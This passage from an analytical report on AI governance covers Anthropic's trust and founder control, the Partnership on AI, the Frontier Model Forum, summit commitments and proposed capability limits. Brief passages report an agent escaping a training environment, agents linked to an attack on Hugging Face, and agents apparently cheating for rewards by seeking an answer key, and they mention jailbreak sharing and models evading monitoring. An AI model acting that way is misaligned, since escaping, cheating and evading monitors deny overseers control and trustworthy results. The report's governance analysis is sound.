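The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three if most of them agree. Otherwise, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Issuing more stock does not dilute the 50.1%. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake, but Lichtenberg calculated that a co-founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the group votes.

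The founders can choose to give up their control ten years after the listing, and it lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' control ends, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for anyone to take over the board quickly.

The large technology companies that have invested in Anthropic have few votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in Class N shares. They may have influence in other ways, since Anthropic depends on its suppliers for chips, computing capacity and some of its financing. Neither the trust nor the founders' special share protects the company from pressure of this kind.

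The safety and risk committee, one of two board committees that matter for the trust, consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report. The trust fills both of their board seats, so the trustees can in effect change the committee's membership by replacing them.

The nominating and governance committee handles appointments and can challenge some of the trust's choices. Stock exchange rules would normally require such a committee to consist of independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". This exemption allows Daniela Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee.

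### If the trust and the founders disagree

Suppose the trustees want to replace a director who keeps accepting weak evidence that new models are safe, and the founders object. The outcome depends on which seat the director holds.

For three of the trust's four seats, the trustees should win a dispute with the founders. The trustees can use the Class T share to remove the director and elect a successor, and the founders' 50.1% does not apply to the trust's seats. The founders can object in private or in public, but they have no formal way to block the change.

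The fourth is a "designated" seat with an additional check. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, if the trustees remove this director without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can refuse to approve the removal, and the company's employees then vote on it. The director leaves if the employees support the trust and stays if they support the committee. The co-founders receive none of the employees' Class E shares, so they cannot vote a second time as staff.

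The dispute may not end with the director's removal, because the committee can also reject the trust's choice for the designated seat and send that decision to the employees. The trustees might win the vote on removal but lose the vote on their candidate. The founders could not then install their own candidate, but the trust would have to find someone else or leave the seat empty.

Shareholders fill the three remaining seats by general vote. If the director holds one of these seats, the trustees can do nothing and a majority of the founders decides the outcome.

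The designated seat matters most because the trust needs four seats for a majority and can fill only three without facing this check. The founders also control three, so a vote of Anthropic's employees could decide a serious conflict between the trust and the founders.

As the TechCrunch report noted, this seems to formalize the power that OpenAI's staff used to bring back Sam Altman in 2023. A vote has advantages over a mass threat to resign, since it settles one question and leaves the company intact. But employees work for the executives whose judgment is in dispute, and many presumably own stock that would lose value if the trust slowed the company down. The trustees would have to explain themselves to the staff far better than OpenAI's directors did, and they might not be free to do so if the dispute concerned a secret test result.

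### What the trust has done so far

The trust's influence is clearest in the directors it has elected. Most of them have run large organisations, and Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Someone with that background should know how to question a claim that a new product is safe. But Anthropic's executives seem pleased with these choices. Daniela Amodei welcomed Narasimhan warmly, and nothing public suggests that the trust has ever elected or removed a director against the company's wishes.

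The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly those about the risks of AI and its effects on society. They reportedly recommended a limited release of Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. If so, this is the closest the trust is known to have come to shaping a release. The effect of advice is harder to assess than that of an appointment, because outsiders cannot tell whether the advice changed the executives' plans or matched a choice they had already made.

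The lack of open conflict could mean that the trustees and founders want the same things, which is likely, since the founders' company chose the first trustees. Executives may also avoid plans that they know the trustees would oppose, or the trustees may be too deferential. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these explanations is right.

### Could shareholders abolish the trust?

The trust's early critics focused on its secrecy and on how easily shareholders might get rid of it. The AI Lab Watch blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms, that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

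Anthropic's lawyers described three ways to make important changes to the trust. The trustees and shareholders could agree to a change. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and directors could also approve one. A large enough majority of shareholders could also act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", since an untested body might behave badly. The majority required would rise as the trust gained power, but in 2023 Anthropic did not say how high.

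According to reports on the October filing, holders of ordinary shares can end the trust if 85% vote to do so. The trust can also end its own role if the board approves.

An 85% threshold is very high for a public company. The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic's stock. If they wanted to keep the trust, the holders of nearly all the other shares would have to vote against it. This protection will weaken as the founders give their shares away. It would not apply if the founders themselves opposed the trust, though they would still need most outside shareholders to vote with them.

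The company's charter also protects the trust. loops read the September version and found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Under the October filing, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T share.

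In early October, two documents that matter alongside the charter were still secret: the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, and a voting agreement that might commit the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Loops urged Anthropic to publish both and thought the listing might make it do so. The prospectus does describe the main rules, including how trustees join and how long they serve, which answers much of the early criticism.

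A summary of the agreements is still not enough to judge whether the trust could survive a hostile campaign, because the exact wording matters. For example, 85% could mean 85% of all shares or only of the votes cast, which makes a great difference because many small shareholders never vote.

### Who chooses the trustees, and what they know

The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They elect their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Morley and colleagues compare this with how the directors of a nonprofit hospital choose new members. The risk is that a small group keeps appointing people who think alike. Frazier called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

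If Anthropic's executives chose the trustees, they would be choosing their own overseers, and if shareholders did, the trust would probably come to resemble an ordinary board. A better option might be to let outside institutions, such as universities or scientific academies, nominate candidates for one or two of the five places. The trustees could still reject unsuitable candidates, but they would have to consider people from outside their own circle.

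A more pressing criticism is that the trustees know too little about AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic says the trust should include expertise in AI safety, and Christiano provided it in 2023. The current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics.

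In the trust's defence, its main task is to choose good directors, and experience of running institutions helps with that. Bernanke led a central bank through a financial crisis. Stubbs advises the US government on defence and technology, and uses AI in his own research. The trustees can request technical help from Anthropic, though it would come from staff of the company they are meant to check.

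That defence would be stronger if the directors had the missing expertise, but the two members of the safety and risk committee are a drug company executive and a former finance chief. Both can ask sensible questions about risk, but neither has the background to notice that a test for deception was badly designed or that a model might have recognised it was being tested. OpenAI's committee has other faults, but it includes two AI researchers.

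### The founders' power

Mowshowitz also expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and says they can overrule the trust if the employees support them. This is true of the designated seat, but the trust can still fill its other three seats as it likes, and the founders cannot use their votes to take those seats away.

Anthropic argues in its filing that the founders are especially well suited to protect its mission. Without their special share, the general vote would belong to Class A shareholders, many of whom would want Anthropic to release models sooner and earn more from them. The founders have often warned about the dangers of AI, and Dario Amodei paused the general release of new advanced models less than two weeks after the listing. Ordinary shareholders would probably not have chosen directors who welcomed that decision.

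Founders can be wrong, and power and success may change what they want. Dario Amodei makes release decisions as chief executive. He also sits on the board that should supervise him, and his sister chairs it. They belong to the group that elects three of the seven directors. Investors have too few votes to stop the founders, so the trust is the main formal check on them within the company.

The trustees could make that check stronger without changing any rules. They could fill the two vacant seats, one on the trust and one on the board, with people who have worked on AI safety and are not close to the founders. They could also publish a short annual account of when they gave advice and whether Anthropic followed it, leaving out anything confidential.

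## The Partnership on AI: best practices written with civil society

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit in which companies, campaign groups, universities and news organisations write voluntary guidance on AI. This guidance could give an oversight body a standard that no single company controls.

The Partnership cannot force anyone to follow its advice. Its framework on AI-generated media is the best test of whether companies follow that advice anyway, because the organisations that signed the framework had to publish an account of how they used it.

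### Who runs the Partnership and who pays

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The founding companies initially funded it with multi-year grants. It is now a tax-exempt American nonprofit that raises money from companies and charitable foundations. Longterm Wiki's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society*, a summary of the Partnership's finances, puts its 2024 revenue at about $9 million.

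According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, companies' main donations cover general running costs, and donors cannot earmark them for a project. This makes it harder for a company to buy a particular conclusion, although a company that dislikes the Partnership's work can still stop giving. Nonprofit partners pay no dues. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) reports that foundations provide a growing share of the budget. Claire Leibowicz runs the Partnership's work on AI and media but did this research separately, as a doctoral student at Oxford.

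The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofit organisations. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, an undated roster, lists eighteen directors. Nine work for companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine come from organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Ford Foundation, the BBC and several universities.

Directors approve the Partnership's overall strategy but do not decide the recommendations in individual documents. This rule allows staff to publish advice that would cost the founding companies money. Directors can still influence which subjects the staff take up.

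A company applies to the board to become a partner and, once accepted, makes an annual contribution. The published terms do not require partners to follow the Partnership's guidance. A company takes on further duties only if it signs up to a particular document.

### Writing the framework on synthetic media

Synthetic media means images, video and audio generated or altered, usually with AI, that often look or sound real. The Partnership spent January 2022 to January 2023 writing a framework for the companies that build the tools, the people who create the media and the platforms that distribute it.

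A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks. Staff also held separate meetings with interested organisations and asked the public to comment on a draft. More than 50 organisations took part, including start-ups, social media platforms, newsrooms and human rights groups. The Partnership deliberately limited the role of government officials, and its own staff had the main say over the wording.

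The Partnership on AI's 2022 draft for public comment, *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct*, consisted largely of firm commitments, but the final version, *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, describes its contents as suggested practices.

| Subject | Draft of 2022 | Final version of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling audiences about AI content | Toolmakers require disclosure where it would affect how people understand the content | Toolmakers take steps to provide ways of disclosing it |
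| Data that helps to detect fakes | Toolmakers commit to sharing relevant data | Toolmakers support research into which data to share |
| Platforms' success at detection | Platforms publish detection rates and errors | No equivalent |

Some of the changes were sensible. The draft expected creators to get consent from anyone they depicted, while the final version makes an exception for reasonable art and satire. Politicians would rarely give satirists permission to depict them. Dropping the detection rates is harder to defend, because those figures would have let outsiders compare platforms and see whether each one was improving.

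In its account of the process, the Partnership does not say who asked for which change. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members contributed to its policy papers. Readers cannot tell whether companies lobbied against the detection rates or whether staff had other reasons for removing them.

### What the signatories reported

Ten organisations backed the framework when it came out in February 2023: Adobe, the BBC, Canada's public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the human rights group WITNESS, and the start-ups D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, and the total eventually reached eighteen.

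Each supporter agreed to take part in discussions and to publish a case report every year. The Partnership said from the start that it would not audit or certify anyone. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) explain in *From Principles to Practices* that the Partnership could not make supporters follow the practices, but could insist that they report on them. It got a report from every supporter, but its website lists only one from each, so the yearly promise seems to have lapsed.

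The reports describe actual decisions. CBC considered using AI to disguise a news source but decided against it, partly because it thought audiences did not yet understand the technology well enough. The BBC used AI to swap the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, and told viewers so in both the narration and on-screen captions.

OpenAI said it withdrew a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was not accurate enough. After that experience, it introduced its image detector slowly. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's internal tests the detector recognised 98% of pictures from the company's DALL-E 3 generator and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of other pictures. OpenAI also began adding information to DALL-E 3 images about their origin.

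Meta's report describes a mistake it made in May 2024, when it began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts. Photographers and other creators found the label on pictures with only minor AI edits, so Meta changed it to "AI info". Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure* describes a related worry, that a simple label showing whether AI was involved can make it harder for people to judge what to trust.

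These reports are useful to other companies facing the same problems, but they are weak evidence that the framework changed anyone's conduct. In 2019, well before the framework existed, Adobe had started its own project to record where images come from. Meta's Oversight Board had recommended wider labelling three months before the "Made with AI" label appeared, so the Partnership deserves little credit for it. OpenAI's case is somewhat better evidence, since OpenAI credits the framework in its report with guiding how it told users about the detector's limits.

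The supporters also chose their own subjects and wrote their own accounts. Leibowicz and Cardona acknowledge that the accounts varied in detail, even though staff pressed hard for more. A company could meet the requirement by describing one careful decision and omitting many careless ones.

Hany Farid, who studies fake images at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work". He pointed out that Stability AI, whose image generator anyone could download, had not signed. He wanted app stores and cloud providers, several of them run by the Partnership's members, to ban services that people use to make sexual images of others without consent.

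Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now objected that the framework did not ask toolmakers to keep toxic material out of their training data. The Partnership later addressed part of this complaint in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025), which draws lessons from all eighteen supporters and recommends checking training data to exclude images of child sexual abuse. Its recommendations, which are also voluntary, include regular compliance reports and internal audits, and it suggests that organisations consider outside verification for high-stakes uses.

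People who had worked on the Partnership's media projects disagreed about whether such guidance works. Leibowicz interviewed thirteen of them, seven from industry, along with ten government policymakers. One industry participant called voluntary guidelines an important first step towards agreement, which lawmakers could later build on. Another, who had worked on such commitments, said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind". The second comment is striking because the speaker had chosen to take part and was talking to a researcher employed by the Partnership.

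### The guidance on releasing AI models

In October 2023 the Partnership published guidance that applies more directly to release decisions. It covers foundation models, which developers train on broad data to serve many purposes. Experts from Meta, Microsoft, universities and civil society helped write it. A 2024 revision added advice for companies that adapt someone else's model, host it or build products on it.

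A developer using *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* first picks the type that fits its model from three options. If more than one fits, the developer should choose the more capable type.

| Type of model | Signs that a model belongs here | Example given |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | It has a narrow task and a low risk of misuse | Music generators |
| Advanced | It works across many subjects, produces realistic fakes or could help with an attack | Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude |
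| Frontier | It goes well beyond existing models or can act directly in the real world | Extremely large models that handle several kinds of data |

The developer then picks a type of release:

- **Open access:** anyone can obtain the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run their own copy.
- **Restricted access:** customers use the model through the developer's own service or another controlled one, which makes it possible to limit and monitor what they do.
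- **Closed development:** only staff and a few outside testers can use the model.
- **Research release:** the developer shares a limited model to demonstrate an idea, and it would need much more work before commercial use.

The website combines the two answers into a list of practices, divided into a minimum and further recommendations. Before giving away a music generator, for example, a company should test the model for bias, harmful output and foreseeable misuse, fix what it finds, and publish the results along with the main facts about how it built the model. It should also build in safety features that users cannot easily remove. After release, it should consider monitoring what users say publicly about the model. It should also make sure the workers who label its data earn more than a local living wage.

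If the company offered the same generator only through its own website, it could withdraw the model when something went wrong, but it cannot withdraw an open release because other people will already have copies. The guidance encourages developers to repeat the review for a major update, such as adding video to a text model.

Some of the categories are out of date. A model counts as frontier if its provider lets it take actions in the real world, which was unusual in 2023. By that test, the model behind Microsoft's Copilot Cowork would count as frontier even if it were ordinary, because Cowork can send emails. The newest entry on the Partnership's timeline for this project is from November 2024.

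The most relevant minimum practice for an oversight body is an ethics review process that sets rules for release, including when the company should not release a model. A board could reasonably ask to see those rules, but the company still writes them. If a model broke into a simulated water utility in six of twenty attempts, a committee could cite the guidance to demand a review, but not to determine whether six was too many.

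The guidance also calls for reviewers from several disciplines when a model has sensitive uses. Its examples of such uses almost exactly match the three triggers for Microsoft's older sensitive-uses review. Microsoft's experts helped with the guidance, so the Partnership probably took the idea from the company. Spreading one company's good practice to others is useful, but Microsoft was already following this recommendation.

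Nobody has to sign the deployment guidance or report on using it, so its influence is harder to trace than the media framework's. The Partnership offered it to the European Union in 2024 as a model for rules on general-purpose AI, and the OECD includes it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Neither fact shows that a company has delayed or changed a release because of the guidance.

### Why Access Now resigned

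Access Now joined the Partnership in 2019, hoping to influence how companies behaved, and left in October 2020. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership.

Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership over policy. It wanted a ban on face recognition and other technology that allows mass surveillance. The Partnership had published an educational resource on face recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. A joint position would have been very difficult to reach because the Partnership's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold face recognition, and the ACLU, which campaigned against it.

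Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. As an example of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to build software that detects deepfakes. The contest was Facebook's own project, which the Partnership had helped to oversee, so it was poor evidence of influence, at least over Facebook. Lyons said that work on fairness and transparency had also affected companies, but declined to name them.

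The later evidence partly supports each side. The case reports gave the public information about companies' decisions that was not available in 2020, and a few companies credited the framework with helping them. But no report shows a company giving up something valuable because the Partnership advised it to. Access Now's narrower complaint, that companies did not routinely consult civil society, is hard to check because the reports were not designed to measure it.

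Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020, according to VentureBeat, but none appears in the partner list in Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. They may have left for reasons unrelated to Access Now's. The ACLU is still a partner.

### Should civil society have a seat?

The best reason to include civil society groups is that they know about harms that companies rarely see and might not think of until after a product is on sale. WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, examined how artists should depict people who have been kidnapped or killed and cannot give consent, and suggested contacting their relatives or estates. Code for Africa studied a manipulated video that caused harm during elections in South Africa.

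Outside groups also make guidance more credible, which gives them leverage. One civil society participant told Leibowicz that the Partnership depends on companies such as Facebook for money, but would lose its identity if it "carries too much water for industry". If enough respected groups left, companies would gain much less from belonging.

The same credibility can be a reason for a campaign group to stay away. Its name on the partner list may reassure the public even when companies ignore its advice, and the meetings take time that a small organisation could spend lobbying for a law. A group that wants an outright ban has the most to lose, since guidance on using a technology responsibly assumes that people will use it.

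Companies, for their part, object that consensus among dozens of organisations is slow, while AI changes quickly. They also cannot safely discuss the details of a dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons, in front of more than a hundred partners. An industry-only body like the Frontier Model Forum avoids some of these problems. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three were planning another body of their own.

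Secrecy is a good reason to limit some technical tests to a small group, but not to exclude civil society from everything else. Fake videos, unfair decisions and low pay for data workers affect people outside the companies, and most of the evidence about these problems can be public. Even on these issues, companies can ignore the Partnership's advice, although nonprofits have equal seats on its board and a say over its strategy.

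### The Partnership in 2026

The Partnership entered its second decade in 2026 with well over a hundred partners. It added thirteen in 2025, and its partners now include the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body. Its recent work includes three reports on AI agents and studies of AI's effects on workers and on human relationships. The Partnership has also set up a European committee, a committee on how businesses use AI, and a council of outside experts to advise on its research.

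Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are partners. Anthropic is not on the partner list in the 2025 report, so one of the leading developers has no formal part in writing the guidance.

Some company representatives on the Partnership's board also help run their employers' oversight bodies. Helen King, who joined the board for Google DeepMind in 2025, co-chairs that company's Responsibility and Safety Council. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's director on the undated roster, is the company's chief responsible AI officer. Eric Horvitz, an earlier Microsoft director, helped lead the Aether committee. Brittany Smith, OpenAI's representative on the same roster, is not among the known members of the company's Safety and Security Committee.

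These personal links make it easier for the Partnership and companies to share ideas with each other, as apparently happened with Microsoft's review triggers. They give the guidance no authority inside a company, because a director of the Partnership has no duty to make an employer adopt it. King could ask DeepMind's council to compare a new model with the Partnership's practices. But the council only advises, and the Launch Review forum that approves Google's models could still approve the model, unless Google wrote the guidance into the forum's rules.

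## The Frontier Model Forum and agreements among AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit through which large AI developers write guidance on severe risks and warn each other about dangers they find in their models. Only companies that can build or deploy the most advanced models may join. The Partnership on AI, by contrast, gives half its board seats to people from nonprofit organisations.

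AI companies have also made joint promises to governments, in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in November 2026. Three weeks after the Paris meeting, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree to limit how capable their systems become.

### How the Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies make up its operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. Members' fees pay for the Forum's work.

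The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require an applicant to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and to acknowledge publicly that such models carry risks. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can be some months behind the leaders and still qualify.

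The Forum is a business association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. Unlike a charity, which has to serve the public, it may serve the common interests of its members. The Forum describes its work as a public benefit and says it does not lobby, although the law would allow it to. It does advise officials. In March 2025 it responded to the US government's request for views on a national AI plan, and Meserole gave testimony for a hearing in June 2026.

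When the founders announced the Forum, they promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" (Frontier Model Forum, *Our purpose*). The Forum's current description of its governance lists only the director and the operating board.

### Reports and a research fund

The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on a few severe dangers, mainly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. In early 2025 it published short papers on the thresholds companies use in their safety frameworks and on how to report the results of biological safety tests. A longer technical report covers frontier capability assessments, the tests developers run to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon.

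This kind of guidance could help a board committee judge whether its company's tests were well designed. For example, a director could ask why the testers had left out a step that other developers consider normal. But each member company still sets its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one.

In October 2023, the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million for research, particularly into better ways of testing models. This was a small sum for four of the richest developers in the world, and far less than Meta alone had given its Oversight Board, but it does pay for researchers who are independent of the companies.

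### What members tell each other

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share safety information, which may be the Forum's most useful achievement. *FMF Information Sharing* divides the information into vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and attempts to corrupt its training data. Threats include details of people trying to break into a model and their methods. Capabilities of concern include signs that a model can help with weapons, hack into computers or act with dangerous independence.

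Suppose one company's testers find a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The same prompt may well work on other companies' models. Under the agreement, the company can send the prompt to the other members in confidence, and they can test it and fix their safeguards before anyone uses it against them. Publishing the prompt would warn more developers, but it would also reveal it to attackers.

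The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety methods, and that this information helped them make their models safer. The Forum has also used the information to write guidance and build test data for questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, such as some questions about biology. It says that its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

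The *Progress Update* does not give the number of exchanges or any example of a release that a company changed or delayed after a warning. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can keep an embarrassing discovery to itself. Meserole has said he joined the Forum because the public and policymakers would need "trusted and credible channels" to learn about AI risks from the industry, but the private channel mainly helps members inform each other.

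The Hugging Face attack shows two ways such a channel can fail. The agreement covers dangerous independence in models, so OpenAI could have warned other members about its agents' message board, but only if its staff had understood it in time. Hugging Face, the main victim, was also outside the group of six companies. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, but it will start with other frontier developers, which would not necessarily include a platform like Hugging Face.

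In a May 2026 paper, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer rules and protections to encourage companies to share information. It suggested that a developer might, for instance, informally brief a regulator on a new capability or early test results. A company has reason to hesitate if that briefing could later become evidence against it.

### What competition law allows

The Forum's members are competitors, which limits what they can agree to do. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar ban. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal regardless of any benefits. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

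Sharing a jailbreak should be easy to defend under antitrust law, because companies that fix the same flaw still compete on price and quality. A common testing method is usually acceptable too, especially if any developer can use it. The risk is much greater if companies agree to delay releases or to stop at a certain level of capability, because a customer could claim that they had conspired to sell a worse product. Members also have to avoid sharing prices, launch dates or research budgets when they discuss safety.

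Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because their race was dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could reply that they were restricting a hazard and not protecting their prices, but it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

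Competition law can also make products safer. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. AI companies that agreed to do no more safety testing than the legal minimum could face similar penalties.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. It created a similar exemption in 2015, when it let companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, initially for ten years. An exemption for agreements to limit AI capability would be far more controversial, since it could let the largest developers decide how capable everyone's models may be.

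### From Seoul to Paris

Companies can also make public promises to governments instead of private agreements with each other. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included all six Forum companies, Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risk below it. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that point. The promise was strong as written, but each company could choose its own definition of intolerable.

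Twelve companies had published frameworks by 2025, when researchers scored them in the comparison that found little oversight by boards. The companies earned between 8% and 35% of the available marks. Few had set numerical limits on risk or said clearly which capabilities would make them pause development. The Seoul commitments were meant to settle both points, so most signatories kept their promise to publish a framework better than their promise to define limits. Google also appeared to break a summit promise when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

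On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four research or civil society groups as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

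| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 at first, later 20 | 10 on the first list, 9 on the later one |
| Forum companies that signed | All six | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Main promises by developers | Publish a safety framework and define intolerable risks | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down and share news of serious incidents |
| Promise to stop | Yes, if the company cannot keep a risk below its own limit | No common limit at which to stop |
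| Deadline | February 2025 | None |

The United States, China, Google, Meta and Amazon did not sign in Paris. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

The complaint is fair because many of the promises are heavily qualified. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They are only "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight. A company whose oversight body has no budget or vote could sign that commitment without changing anything.

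Other parts of the Paris Call are more specific than anything in the Seoul commitments. The developers promised shutdown mechanisms that work during training and internal use as well as after release, so the promise covers tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which could let outsiders compare companies without relying on each company's account of its own success. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also lists verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian version does not.

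### The argument over capability limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

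OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. It says its pause in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost". But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. An agreement on limits would have to restrain competition without letting a few companies divide the market among themselves.

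They suggested using perplexity as the measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed about a week earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

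Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main one is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from this stage. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability:

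| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet o1 scores more than 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is less capable than o3. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Each of these groups of models would have counted as almost equally safe under a limit on loss.

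Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to the limit by changing their training or the format of the test to get a more convenient number. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning because the limit would not count it, and that could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. A model that learns by earning rewards can learn to cheat for them, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done when they looked for an answer key.

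The companies' figures are not directly comparable either, because each company measured loss on its own private code. Outsiders can compare how quickly two companies are improving, but they cannot tell which is ahead. A limit shared by all the companies would need a single test, and whoever held it would have to keep it secret so that no company could train on the answers.

Pachocki had suggested basing the limits on loss and other measurements, so Kaplan's examples weaken the case for a limit on loss alone more than they weaken Pachocki's proposal. Both agree that the limits should keep AI from advancing faster than people's ability to monitor it. Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. That combination is harder to game but harder to turn into a rule, because companies would have to agree on what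 to do when the measures conflict.

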